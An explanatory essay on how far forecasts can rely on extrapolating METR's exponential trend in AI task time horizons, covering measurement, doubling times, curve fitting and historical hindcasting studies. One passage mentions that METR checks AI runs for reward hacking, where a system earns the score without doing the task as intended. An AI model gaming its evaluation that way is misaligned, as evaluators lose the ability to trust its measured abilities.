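# How much weight an AI forecast can place on a single exponential trend

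## The METR graph and the forecasts people hang on it

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests how capable AI systems are. In March 2025 it published a graph of the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled human needs to do them. Newer systems have completed longer and longer tasks, and their points lie near a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step upward multiplies the length by the same amount. Many people have extrapolated this line, extending it beyond the last data point, to predict when future events will happen, such as the automation of AI research or the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of what a skilled human can do.

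In an article by Grace Huckins in MIT Technology Review on 5 February 2026, Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, said that you should "absolutely not tie your life to this graph", but also that she bets the trend will hold. Both remarks can be sensible, since a person may expect a trend to continue and still refuse to stake anything irreplaceable on it. How much someone should stake on the forecast depends on how strongly a single trend can support it.

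The warning came after METR added Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to its running page of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on 19 December 2025. The model's time horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, the highest value up to then, according to The Decoder's article *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Some people who work on AI reacted with alarm. The upper limit of the measurement was over 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise from limited test data. Investors, including the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, were reading the graph too. Von Arx told Huckins, in a remark that the journalist Derek Thompson repeats, that people were "reading too much into the graph" in "a bunch of ways".

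People have drawn different conclusions from the METR graph. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who took it as proof that AGI is close, safety advocates who took it as a sign of catastrophe, and chief executives who changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has called the graph "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Nathan Witkin quotes this praise in a hostile essay, *Against the METR graph*, and treats the graph's popularity as a worrying sign of how easily experts accept flawed research.

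*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by Ajeya Cotra of METR, describes a forecast based on the graph's trend line. When she made her forecasts for 2026, the best measured system could handle tasks of about five hours, and that length had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. Two doublings would make 20 hours, so the trend pointed to somewhat less than that by the end of 2026. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours. In February, METR measured the next Claude model at about 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

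### From tasks to a time horizon

The vertical axis shows the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes with a given probability. Task length means how long the task takes a skilled human. The probability is 50% unless stated otherwise. METR estimates the time horizon in several steps, each of which adds its own assumptions.

METR starts with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a success criterion that a program can check. To find out how long each task takes a person, METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI system, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt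 distorts less than it would an ordinary average.

For some tasks, METR has no reliable human times and uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task works. The missing times matter most for the long tasks, because people had timed only five of the 31 in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the enlarged version of the test.

The AI system then attempts the same tasks. METR connects the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and does six independent runs per task, around a thousand in all. Reviewers look for reward hacking, where a system gets the score without doing the task as intended, and re-score the runs where they find it.

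METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that here falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones, with the logarithm of human time along the bottom. One way to write it is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where *t* is the human time for a task, *p* the system's chance of success, and *b* how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the right-hand side is one half, whatever the value of *b*. So *h* is the 50% time horizon.

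In an invented example, a system attempts five tasks six times each. It succeeds six times on a task that takes people 4 minutes, five times on a 15-minute task, three times on a one-hour task, once on a four-hour task and never on a 16-hour task. The fitted curve crosses 80% at about 22 minutes and 50% at about one hour, which is the system's time horizon. With so few tasks, one more success on the four-hour task would change both numbers a good deal.

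Real curves can be much flatter than the invented one. The Decoder gives Claude Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. Anyone who quotes "nearly five hours" for that model is using the 50% horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time.

METR uses the horizon to measure how hard a task is, in terms of how long it takes a human. People often mistake it for how long an AI system can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a system with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time, or it may run all night and fail. Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a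 complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous attempts.

The 50% can also mislead. In practice, it is more like an average across tasks of that length than an even chance of success on each one. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

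### Doublings, and the series so far

A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double, called its doubling time. An interview with Beth Barnes of METR, *The most important graph in AI right now*, describes the early trend as a horizon of 15 minutes, then 30 minutes seven months later, and an hour seven months after that. A horizon that starts at *H*₀ and has doubling time *D* reaches *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*) after time *t*.

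On a linear scale, such a series stays near the bottom of the graph for years and then rises steeply. METR's graph can instead use a logarithmic scale, on which the distance from 15 minutes to 30 equals the distance from 8 hours to 16. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. The logarithmic scale makes the early models visible, but it also makes large uncertainties at the top look small, because a gap of dozens of hours there takes up no more room than a gap of a few minutes lower down.

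In the table, the rounded values come from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the first figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from The Decoder, and the rest come from METR.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Interval, or other published values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes | 3.5 minutes in METR's January 2026 table |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | – |
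| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours | 2 h 17 min in METR's FAQ; 3 h 34 min in the January table |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min when first published | upper limit over 20 hours; 5 h 20 min in the January table |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | on METR's graph since May 2026 | at least 16 hours | METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable |

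The last column matters as much as the one before it. METR re-estimated 14 models for the January table, and in March it corrected a fitting mistake that had inflated recent values by up to about a fifth. Those revisions are small beside the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, whose upper end is 13 times its lower end, a spread of almost four doublings. Lee reports that David Rein of METR insisted the organisation meant the phrase "extremely noisy" literally. METR can set both ends of a system's range only if its collection includes tasks the system fails as well as tasks it solves, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Testers call this saturation, meaning that the tasks have become too easy to tell the best systems apart. Lee concludes that nobody could say whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

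Estimates of the doubling time depend heavily on which years go into them. METR's original figure, for models from 2019 to early 2025, was about seven months. The January 2026 release gave these values, to which the last column adds the yearly growth that each implies:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| from 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| from 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
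| from 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

A post on the forum LessWrong about the same release is titled *METR time horizons now 10x year*. A tenfold yearly increase would fall between the rates in the last two rows. In November 2026 METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

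The choice of doubling time can move a forecast by more than a year. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take 3.8 more doublings. That would happen in January 2027 if each doubling takes 89 days, or in spring 2028 if each takes the original seven months. Both dates are based on METR's measurements, and neither allows for the possibility that the true starting point was 5 hours or 66.

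### Three claims in one line

A forecast such as "AI will do a month's work by 2027, so this profession has a year left" combines three claims that need different evidence, and a person can accept one while rejecting the next.

**The past data fit an exponential.** In its March 2025 paper, METR fitted a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola (a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date) to the time horizons of models released since 2019. The exponential fitted much better than either alternative. METR also rejected the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then levels off, because it saw no sign of slowing and because the early half of such a curve gives very little information about where it will level off. Critics dispute parts of the fit. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found the doubling time much more robust than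 the horizons themselves.

**The exponential will continue.** Von Arx was betting on this. A good fit to past data gives her bet only limited support, because METR rejected the sigmoid on the grounds that no slowdown has shown up yet, and that would also have been true the day before a slowdown. An account of what drives the growth, and whether those drivers can keep going, would support the bet better. The LessWrong post attempts one. It accepts the faster pace since 2024 but expects a return to a slower one in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and so has less room to expand. Even so, it says the current pace suggests a median of about three years to AGI.

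The graph gives the least support to the assumption that **a given horizon implies a given event in the world**, yet most of the dramatic forecasts depend on it. METR denies that an eight-hour horizon, the length of a working day, would let AI automate all jobs. Its timings reflect how long tasks take a new hire or freelancer without background knowledge, who may do far less in the same time than an experienced employee. The tasks come mainly from software and related fields, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score.

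Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that a system with 50% success on 16-hour tasks is transformative for a researcher who checks each result and throws away the failures, but a disaster for a company that sends the output straight to customers, because autonomous commercial use needs a success rate of 95% to 99.9%, depending on the field. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few flawed tasks could ruin the estimate.

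Critics disagree about how useful the graph remains despite these problems. Witkin thinks we can learn "almost nothing" from it about whether AI will replace knowledge workers or endanger anyone. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, grants that METR's charts may be narrowly correct about benchmark performance, but he objects to applying their task lengths to ordinary work. He reads figures from inside OpenAI and Google as showing that AI there completes tasks of roughly 16 and 9 minutes, respectively, with 80% success, when the benchmark trend would suggest many hours. If Naam is right, the line could keep rising as Von Arx expects, and a forecast that translated its hours directly into finished work would still be badly wrong.

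## The mathematics of extending an exponential

Two numbers fix a straight line on a logarithmic scale: how high it starts and how steeply it rises. Anyone who reads a date off METR's graph combines those two numbers with a threshold of their own choosing. Let *H*(*t*) be the time horizon at time *t*, and *D* the doubling time. The line is then

$$\log_2 H(t) = a + \frac{t}{D}$$

A logarithm to base 2 counts doublings. The left-hand side goes up by one whenever the horizon doubles, which takes a time *D*. The constant *a* is the level at the start, the logarithm of the first horizon *H*₀. To find the time *t*\* at which the horizon reaches some threshold *T*, put *T* in place of *H* and rearrange:

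$$t^{*} = D\left(\log_2 T - a\right) = D \log_2 \frac{T}{H_0}$$

So the wait is the number of doublings still to go, multiplied by how long each one takes.

### From twelve hours to a working month

A working month of 167 hours is 13.9 times Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon, a gap of 3.8 doublings (log₂ 13.9). METR's doubling time was 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days for models since 2023, and 196 days for models since 2019. Starting in early February 2026, 3.8 doublings of 89 days would take 338 days and end in January 2027. Doublings of 131 days would end in June 2027, and doublings of 196 days in February 2028, or in spring 2028 if 196 days is rounded up to seven months.

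Moving the start across its 95% confidence interval, which *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives as 5.3 to 66 hours, changes the dates a lot:

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | 89 days each | 131 days each | 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 hours | 1.3 | June 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | April 2027 | November 2027 | October 2028 |

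This table illustrates how the formula behaves and is not a forecast. The earliest date, June 2026, combines the most favorable starting point with the fastest slope, and the latest, October 2028, combines the least favorable starting point with the slowest slope, so both are less likely than the dates in the middle. However, every date in the table assumes that the doubling time never changes again.

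METR's later measurements have done little to narrow the range of values in the table. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, the three lines through 12 hours gave horizons of about 25, 20 and 17 hours. METR could establish only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours, which is consistent with all three. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. This supports the exponential shape of the trend but doesn't determine its slope.

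The one rough estimate in hours comes from Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, not from METR. In a chart that Naam reproduces, Todd used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The three lines through 12 hours reach roughly 113, 55 and 33 hours in November 2026. If Todd's figure refers to 50% success, it falls on the slowest line, and the 66-hour starting point was far too high. Cotra's guess in March was much higher, at more than 100 hours by the end of the year, which needs a doubling time of about 108 days or less.

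### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

Suppose the true doubling time is longer than the fitted one by Δ*D*, and the true starting horizon is smaller than the measured one by a factor *k*. To a first approximation, with *n* doublings to go, the date moves back by

$$\Delta t^{*} \approx n\,\Delta D + D \log_2 k$$

The second term, the error from the level, doesn't depend on the threshold. If Opus 4.6 really had a horizon of 6 hours, every forecast date moves later by one doubling time, whether the threshold is a week of work or a decade of it.

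The slope error in the first term grows with distance, because each further doubling adds another Δ*D*. METR's fastest and slowest doubling times differ by 107 days, so they give dates for a working month that are 13 months apart. For a working year of 2,000 hours, 7.4 doublings away, the dates are November 2027 and January 2030, a gap of 26 months.

Whether an error in the level or in the slope matters more depends on how far ahead the forecast reaches. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, and a 10% error in the slope takes twelve doublings to add up to that much. Twelve doublings would take a 12-hour horizon to about 25 working years, so on these figures an error in the level matters more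 for shorter thresholds.

That comparison understates the uncertainty in the slope, because it leaves out the choice of which years to fit. METR (2026) gives an interval of 107 to 161 days around its 131-day figure, which would put the working month anywhere from March to October 2027. That interval covers only the uncertainty within one fit. Fitting the models since 2024 instead, or those since 2019, moves the date outside that range in one direction or the other.

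A forecast can also get the level and slope wrong together. When METR enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks for the same January release, its estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, but rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones made the line steeper, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Starting from 12 hours, that change alone moves the forecast date for reaching a working month from October 2027 to June 2027. The two fits used mostly the same AI systems, so the four-month difference came largely from the change in the test.

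The threshold can also be wrong, and it enters the formula the same way the starting level does. Naam reports estimates that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster than the newcomers whom METR times. Someone who means a month of that expert's work may need a threshold ten times higher, or 3.3 more doublings, which adds between 10 and 21 months. Cotra gives a reason the threshold could instead be lower. A month-long software project can often be split into shorter pieces, so agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. She doubts this would fully work, since splitting up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. If it did, the milestone would arrive about one doubling before the trend line reaches 167 hours.

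The formula also assumes that every doubling is an equal increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by fitting a flexible curve to the relation between human time and difficulty for AI. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. The best systems crossed the flat stretch in 2023 and 2024, between GPT-4 and o1. If Fithian is right, part of the fast growth in fits that begin in those years may come from doublings that were easier to achieve, and the same underlying progress would produce fewer doublings later.

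### Three curves through the same points

So far the line has stayed straight. The harder problem is that a series can look straight while it belongs to a curve that is about to do something else. An invented example shows how easily this happens. Someone measures a horizon five times, one period apart, and gets 10, 20, 39, 82 and 161 minutes. The table compares these measurements with three curves and then extends each curve:

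| Period | Measured (minutes) | Exponential | Sigmoid | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 10.3 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 39 | 40 | 41 | 38 |
| 3 | 82 | 80 | 84 | 78 |
| 4 | 161 | 160 | 162 | 164 |
| 6 | – | 640 | 465 | 837 |
| 8 | – | 2,560 | 796 | 5,340 |
| 10 | – | 10,240 | 946 | 45,900 |

The exponential doubles every period. The sigmoid has a ceiling of 1,000 minutes. In the superexponential, the first doubling takes 1.08 periods and each later one takes 5% less time than the one before. All three curves pass within 6% of every measurement, and METR's intervals are far wider than that. By period 10, the sigmoid is at about two working days, the exponential at one working month and the superexponential at four and a half working months.

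The algebra of the sigmoid explains the trouble. One common form is

$$H(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-(t-m)/\tau}}$$

where *K* is the ceiling, *m* the date of the inflection point and τ sets the early growth rate. Long before *m*, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is almost exactly

$$H(t) \approx K e^{-m/\tau} \cdot e^{t/\tau}$$

which is an exponential. The ceiling and the inflection date appear only in the product *K*e^(−*m*/τ). Double the ceiling, move the inflection point one early doubling time later, and the early part of the curve hardly changes. That is why METR warns that small differences in early data yield "wildly different asymptotes", an asymptote being the level at which the curve flattens out.

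Even the inflection point of a sigmoid is easy to miss. The curve has then reached half its ceiling and half the value its original exponential would have had, which puts it one doubling behind. A forecaster who expected a 24-hour time horizon from Opus 4.6 and got METR's estimate of 12 hours could not have called that a slowdown, because 24 hours is well inside METR's interval.

The superexponential has a ceiling of another kind. If each doubling takes a fixed fraction *s* of the time of the last, with *s* below 1, then *n* doublings take

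$$D_0\,(1 + s + s^2 + \dots + s^{n-1}) = D_0\,\frac{1 - s^n}{1 - s}$$

This sum never exceeds *D*₀/(1 − *s*) for any *n*. In the invented series that limit is 21.6 periods, by which time the horizon would be infinite. No real quantity becomes infinite, so this curve must also break down, but it may describe the years before then better than a straight line would.

A few high points at the end of a series make it similarly hard to tell a one-time jump from a steeper slope. A jump brings all later dates forward by the same amount, while a steeper slope brings distant dates forward more. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes this ambiguity in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that helps to build better AI). He grants that, from public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single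 step and the pace hadn't otherwise changed. He thinks a few scores from Anthropic's unreleased models, which most forecasters can't see, rule this out. Including the newest of those models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

### The trillion-pound baby and the geyser

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, calls extending an exponential trend too far the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby may double its weight in its first four months, but it won't keep doubling at that rate. If it did, a newborn of seven and a half pounds would pass a trillion pounds at the age of twelve. Marcus applies the term to a prediction that Anthropic would have revenue of $2 trillion in 2030, and to extensions of METR's graph. He lists several things that could slow the trend. Energy or chips may run short. Companies may be building tools around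 the kind of software work that scores well on the benchmark, an approach that can bring only limited gains. Formal checking works well in code and mathematics but may help less with less well-defined problems, and current methods may never fix some weaknesses, such as hallucination.

Marcus is surely right that the doubling must end. He quotes a joke that METR's horizons will reach 580 times the age of the universe, which is 52 doublings from 16 hours and would take between 13 and 28 years at METR's three rates. The trend will break before then. But a horizon of one working month was less than four doublings from Opus 4.6's, and the absurdity of 52 doublings has no bearing on whether the trend will continue that far. Marcus suggests possible causes for the trend's end but gives no date for any of them.

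The baby's growth is also easier to forecast than AI's. We know the baby will stop growing because we have seen other babies grow up, and we could not have learned this from its weights in the first four months alone. We have no mature AI industries to use for a similar comparison.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential ends. Epidemics run out of people to infect, and the airspeed record levelled off at about 3,500 km/h after several generations of engine had each reached their limits. But he collects cases where forecasters predicted a levelling-off much too early. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, energy forecasters kept predicting the same for the growth of solar power, and a team at Wharton fitted a curve that levels off to METR's data just before the next model exceeded it.

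These cases show that people can predict too early that a trend will bend, but not how often they do, because Alexander chose cases where such predictions had failed. In his own airspeed example, people who expected the trend to continue would have been wrong.

For a trend whose cause nobody understands, Alexander proposes Lindy's Law, a rule for guessing how much longer something will last from its age. He gives the example of a geyser with a sign showing the time since its last eruption. An eruption in the next hour is quite likely if the sign shows ten minutes, but very unlikely if it shows 100,000 years, because you would have to have arrived at the very end of an enormous cycle.

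The rule follows from one assumption, that you come upon the process at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life already past is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A process of age *A* lasts another *R* years only if that fraction is below *A*/(*A* + *R*), so

$$P(\text{lasts at least another } R) = \frac{A}{A + R}$$

Setting this to one half gives *R* = *A*, so the median remaining life equals the age. Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, so its age and median remaining life are both seven years. The chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%, which matches his figure.

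Alexander's rule works rather well for Marcus's four-month-old baby. It gives a median of four more months of doubling and less than a 2% chance that the doubling lasts until the age of 18. The trillion-pound baby is therefore very unlikely under the rule, and Alexander and Marcus disagree less about the mathematics than their difference in tone suggests.

For a seven-year-old trend, the middle 90% of the rule's range for the time remaining runs from about four months to 133 years, which is too wide to be much use as a forecast. The mean is infinite, so Alexander's phrase "on average" is correct only if it means the median. The answer also depends on the start date, and Alexander says to count from the last change in the trend. If growth sped up in 2024, the fast trend was only two years old when Opus 4.6 came out, and it had an even chance of ending within another two. Its chance of lasting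 the 338 days needed to reach a working month was about 68%. The slower trend since 2019 needed to last 745 days, but because it was older, its chance was about 77%. Neither percentage includes the uncertainty in the 12-hour starting point.

The rule estimates when the slope will change, but not whether the curve will then flatten or steepen.

### Looking at the inputs

Alexander would prefer a model of the process to his rule. An engineer who understood ramjets could have worked out their top speed, and an economist could have predicted that no government would pay for something faster. AI forecasters know a fair amount about data centres and their costs. They know less about how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, and nobody can explain why the regular relation between computing power and performance holds.

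Even partial knowledge helps, because a line drawn against the calendar hides what drives it. Suppose every doubling of computing power adds β doublings to the time horizon, and computing power doubles *g* times a year. Then

$$D = \frac{1}{\beta g} \text{ years}$$

If money or chips run short and *g* falls by half, the doubling time doubles, provided β stays the same. A forecaster might predict this slowdown a year or two ahead from the order books for chips. The graph alone would show it only after several low points, when the forecast has already failed. Better algorithms and more researchers would affect β, which is much harder to predict.

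Knowing the date of a bend also shows which forecasts it would delay most. Marcus's warning could be entirely correct and still barely change a near-term forecast. Suppose the horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles every 89 days until the end of 2026, then every 196 days. The forecast date for a horizon of one working month slips by less than two weeks, because the trend has nearly reached that length before the bend. The date for one working year slips by 13 months, from November 2027 to December 2028.

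Inputs can also push the curve upward. The usual reason for expecting superexponential growth is that AI systems may speed up the research that produces better AI systems. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with wide uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it.

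The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find instead that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The cause matters for extrapolation because a speed-up from Anthropic's spending lasts as long as that spending keeps growing, whereas one that comes from AI itself could compound. Outsiders can't currently determine the cause, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Infobae, METR also notes that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more dramatic than it was.

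Mother Jones quotes Cotra telling readers that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". The word "naively" matters because that forecast extends the feedback as well as the trend line. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion and that its view of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment. The 12 months from October 2026 include the January and June 2027 dates for a working month, but end before February 2028.

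## How extrapolated technology trends have turned out

The AI industry is too young to show how its trends end, but many other technologies have decades of records. Researchers can extend a trend using only the data up to a chosen year, then compare the result with what happened later. Statisticians call this hindcasting. Two large studies have used it to measure how far off forecasts from an exponential trend usually are.

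### Sixty-two technologies and six laws

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested forecasts against the past costs of 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer. They used every technology for which they could find at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production data, and the longest series covered 39 years. They measured cost as the inflation-adjusted price of one unit.

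They compared six formulas. The simplest was a general form of Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling. In the general form, a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year, so it follows the same kind of line as METR's, but sloping down. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles, however long that takes. The other four formulas used yearly production, added a time lag or combined several of these ideas.

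For each year in each series, the team fitted the formulas to the earlier data, forecast every later year and compared the logarithm of the forecast with the logarithm of the actual cost. The square root of that error grew roughly in proportion to the extra distance. With *y* for the actual cost, *ŷ* for the forecast and *h* for the number of years ahead, a typical result was

$$\sqrt{\left|\log_{10} y - \log_{10} \hat{y}\right|} \approx 0.17 + 0.025\,h$$

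A forecast was typically off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. These errors are large relative to the improvements being forecast, because most of the technologies improved slowly. If a chemical's cost falls by 7% a year, it only halves over a decade, and an error of a factor of 1.5 is more than half of that change on a logarithmic scale.

One of the formulas, from the economist William Nordhaus, combined Moore's law with Wright's. It fitted past costs well but forecast so erratically that the team dropped it from the comparison. This result is a reason to prefer METR's plain exponential to a curve with more adjustable parameters, and also a reason not to trust any curve just because it fits past data.

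Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. They nearly tied because production had grown exponentially in almost every case, and when production doubles at a steady rate, nobody can tell from the data whether cost falls with time or with experience. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) plots both laws' errors, which were usually in the same direction and of similar size. Because both forecasts rest on the same steady growth, their agreement adds little support to either.

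The two laws' predictions would differ only if the growth rate of production changed, and the database has too few such cases to test them. METR's data have a similar gap, because computing power grew quickly throughout the period the graph covers.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide the error bars on such forecasts should be. They started with 66 technologies, mostly from the same database, and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. They then made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, reaching up to 20 years ahead, each using only the five yearly changes in cost before its starting date.

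Their model is a random walk with drift in the logarithm of cost. If *y* now stands for that logarithm, then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

where the drift μ is the average yearly change and *n* is a random shock with variance σ². The difference from an ordinary fitted line lies in what happens after a shock. Suppose a new process cuts a factory's costs by an extra 20% one year. Someone using a fitted line expects costs to be back on the old line the next year. In a random walk the factory keeps its gain, and later shocks add to it or subtract from it. Farmer and Lafond found that this version forecast better on average, especially over short distances.

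A forecaster in this model starts from the latest value and adds the estimated drift for each year ahead. Two things then go wrong. The estimated drift comes from *m* past changes, so it has a variance of σ²/*m*, and a forecast τ years ahead multiplies the mistake by τ. New shocks also arrive every year and add up to a variance of τσ². The total is

$$\sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

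With six past changes, the variance of the forecast error is about 2.7σ² two years ahead and 12σ² six years ahead. Not knowing the true slope accounts for a quarter of the variance at two years and half of it at six. These figures assume that the forecaster knows σ. If the forecaster estimates σ from the same six changes, the expected squared error is larger by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), where *m* is the number of past changes. Here the factor is 5/3, which gives 4.4 and 20 in units of the estimated variance.

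The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts. Shocks turned out not to be independent, since a year of unusually fast progress tended to follow another. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock, a fraction θ, carry over into the following year:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

Write *A* for the bracket in the earlier formula, τ + τ²/*m*. The error variance, as a multiple of the variance of *v*, is then

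$$(1+\theta)^2 A - 2\theta\left(1 + \frac{A}{m}\right)$$

Dividing by 1 + θ² converts this back into units of σ², the variance of a yearly change. With θ = 0.63, the model matched the observed errors well at nearly every forecast horizon up to 20 years. The average θ across individual technologies was only 0.25, so the higher value may also be making up for other ways in which the model is too simple.

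The table gives the error variance in units of σ² for three lengths of history. The last is the length of the solar panel series in their study.

| Past yearly changes | 2 years ahead, independent shocks | 2 years ahead, θ = 0.63 | 6 years ahead, independent shocks | 6 years ahead, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 24 | 34 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 12 | 20 |
| 33 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 12 |

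A short history adds little error to a two-year forecast. Cutting the history from 33 past changes to six raises the variance by less than a quarter in the corrected version, because most of the error comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. At six years, the same cut raises the variance by more than 60%.

Farmer and Lafond's data include several trends that broke, so their measured errors reflect those breaks. They concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. They did find that forecasts more than about 11 years ahead tended to overestimate progress slightly.

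The price of solar panels had been falling by about 10% a year when Farmer and Lafond (2016) estimated a roughly 5% chance that a panel in 2030 would cost at least as much as in 2013. That probability is more useful than a single predicted price to someone deciding whether to build a factory.

### Twenty gigahertz by 2010

Gelsinger (2001), speaking for the chipmaker Intel in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, predicted that a processor in 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 gigahertz (GHz), or billions of clock cycles per second. The transistor forecast was good. The generation of processors that Intel launched in January 2010 had between 382 million and 2.6 billion transistors. But the fastest standard version ran at 3.86 GHz, so the clock speed forecast was between five and eight times too high.

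Both trends had looked reliable. The number of transistors on Intel's leading processors had doubled every 1.96 years since 1971, and clock speed had risen fifty-fold in the previous decade, doubling every 21 months. A cautious forecast had also just proved much too low, as Gelsinger noted. In 1989 Intel had predicted a processor of over 250 megahertz for 2000.

The industry's 2001 roadmap, reproduced in Kahng (2002), was also optimistic. It gave clock speeds of 11.5 GHz for 2010 and 28.8 GHz for 2016. These figures were partly targets for engineers, but the roadmap's editors kept them far too high until the 2007 edition.

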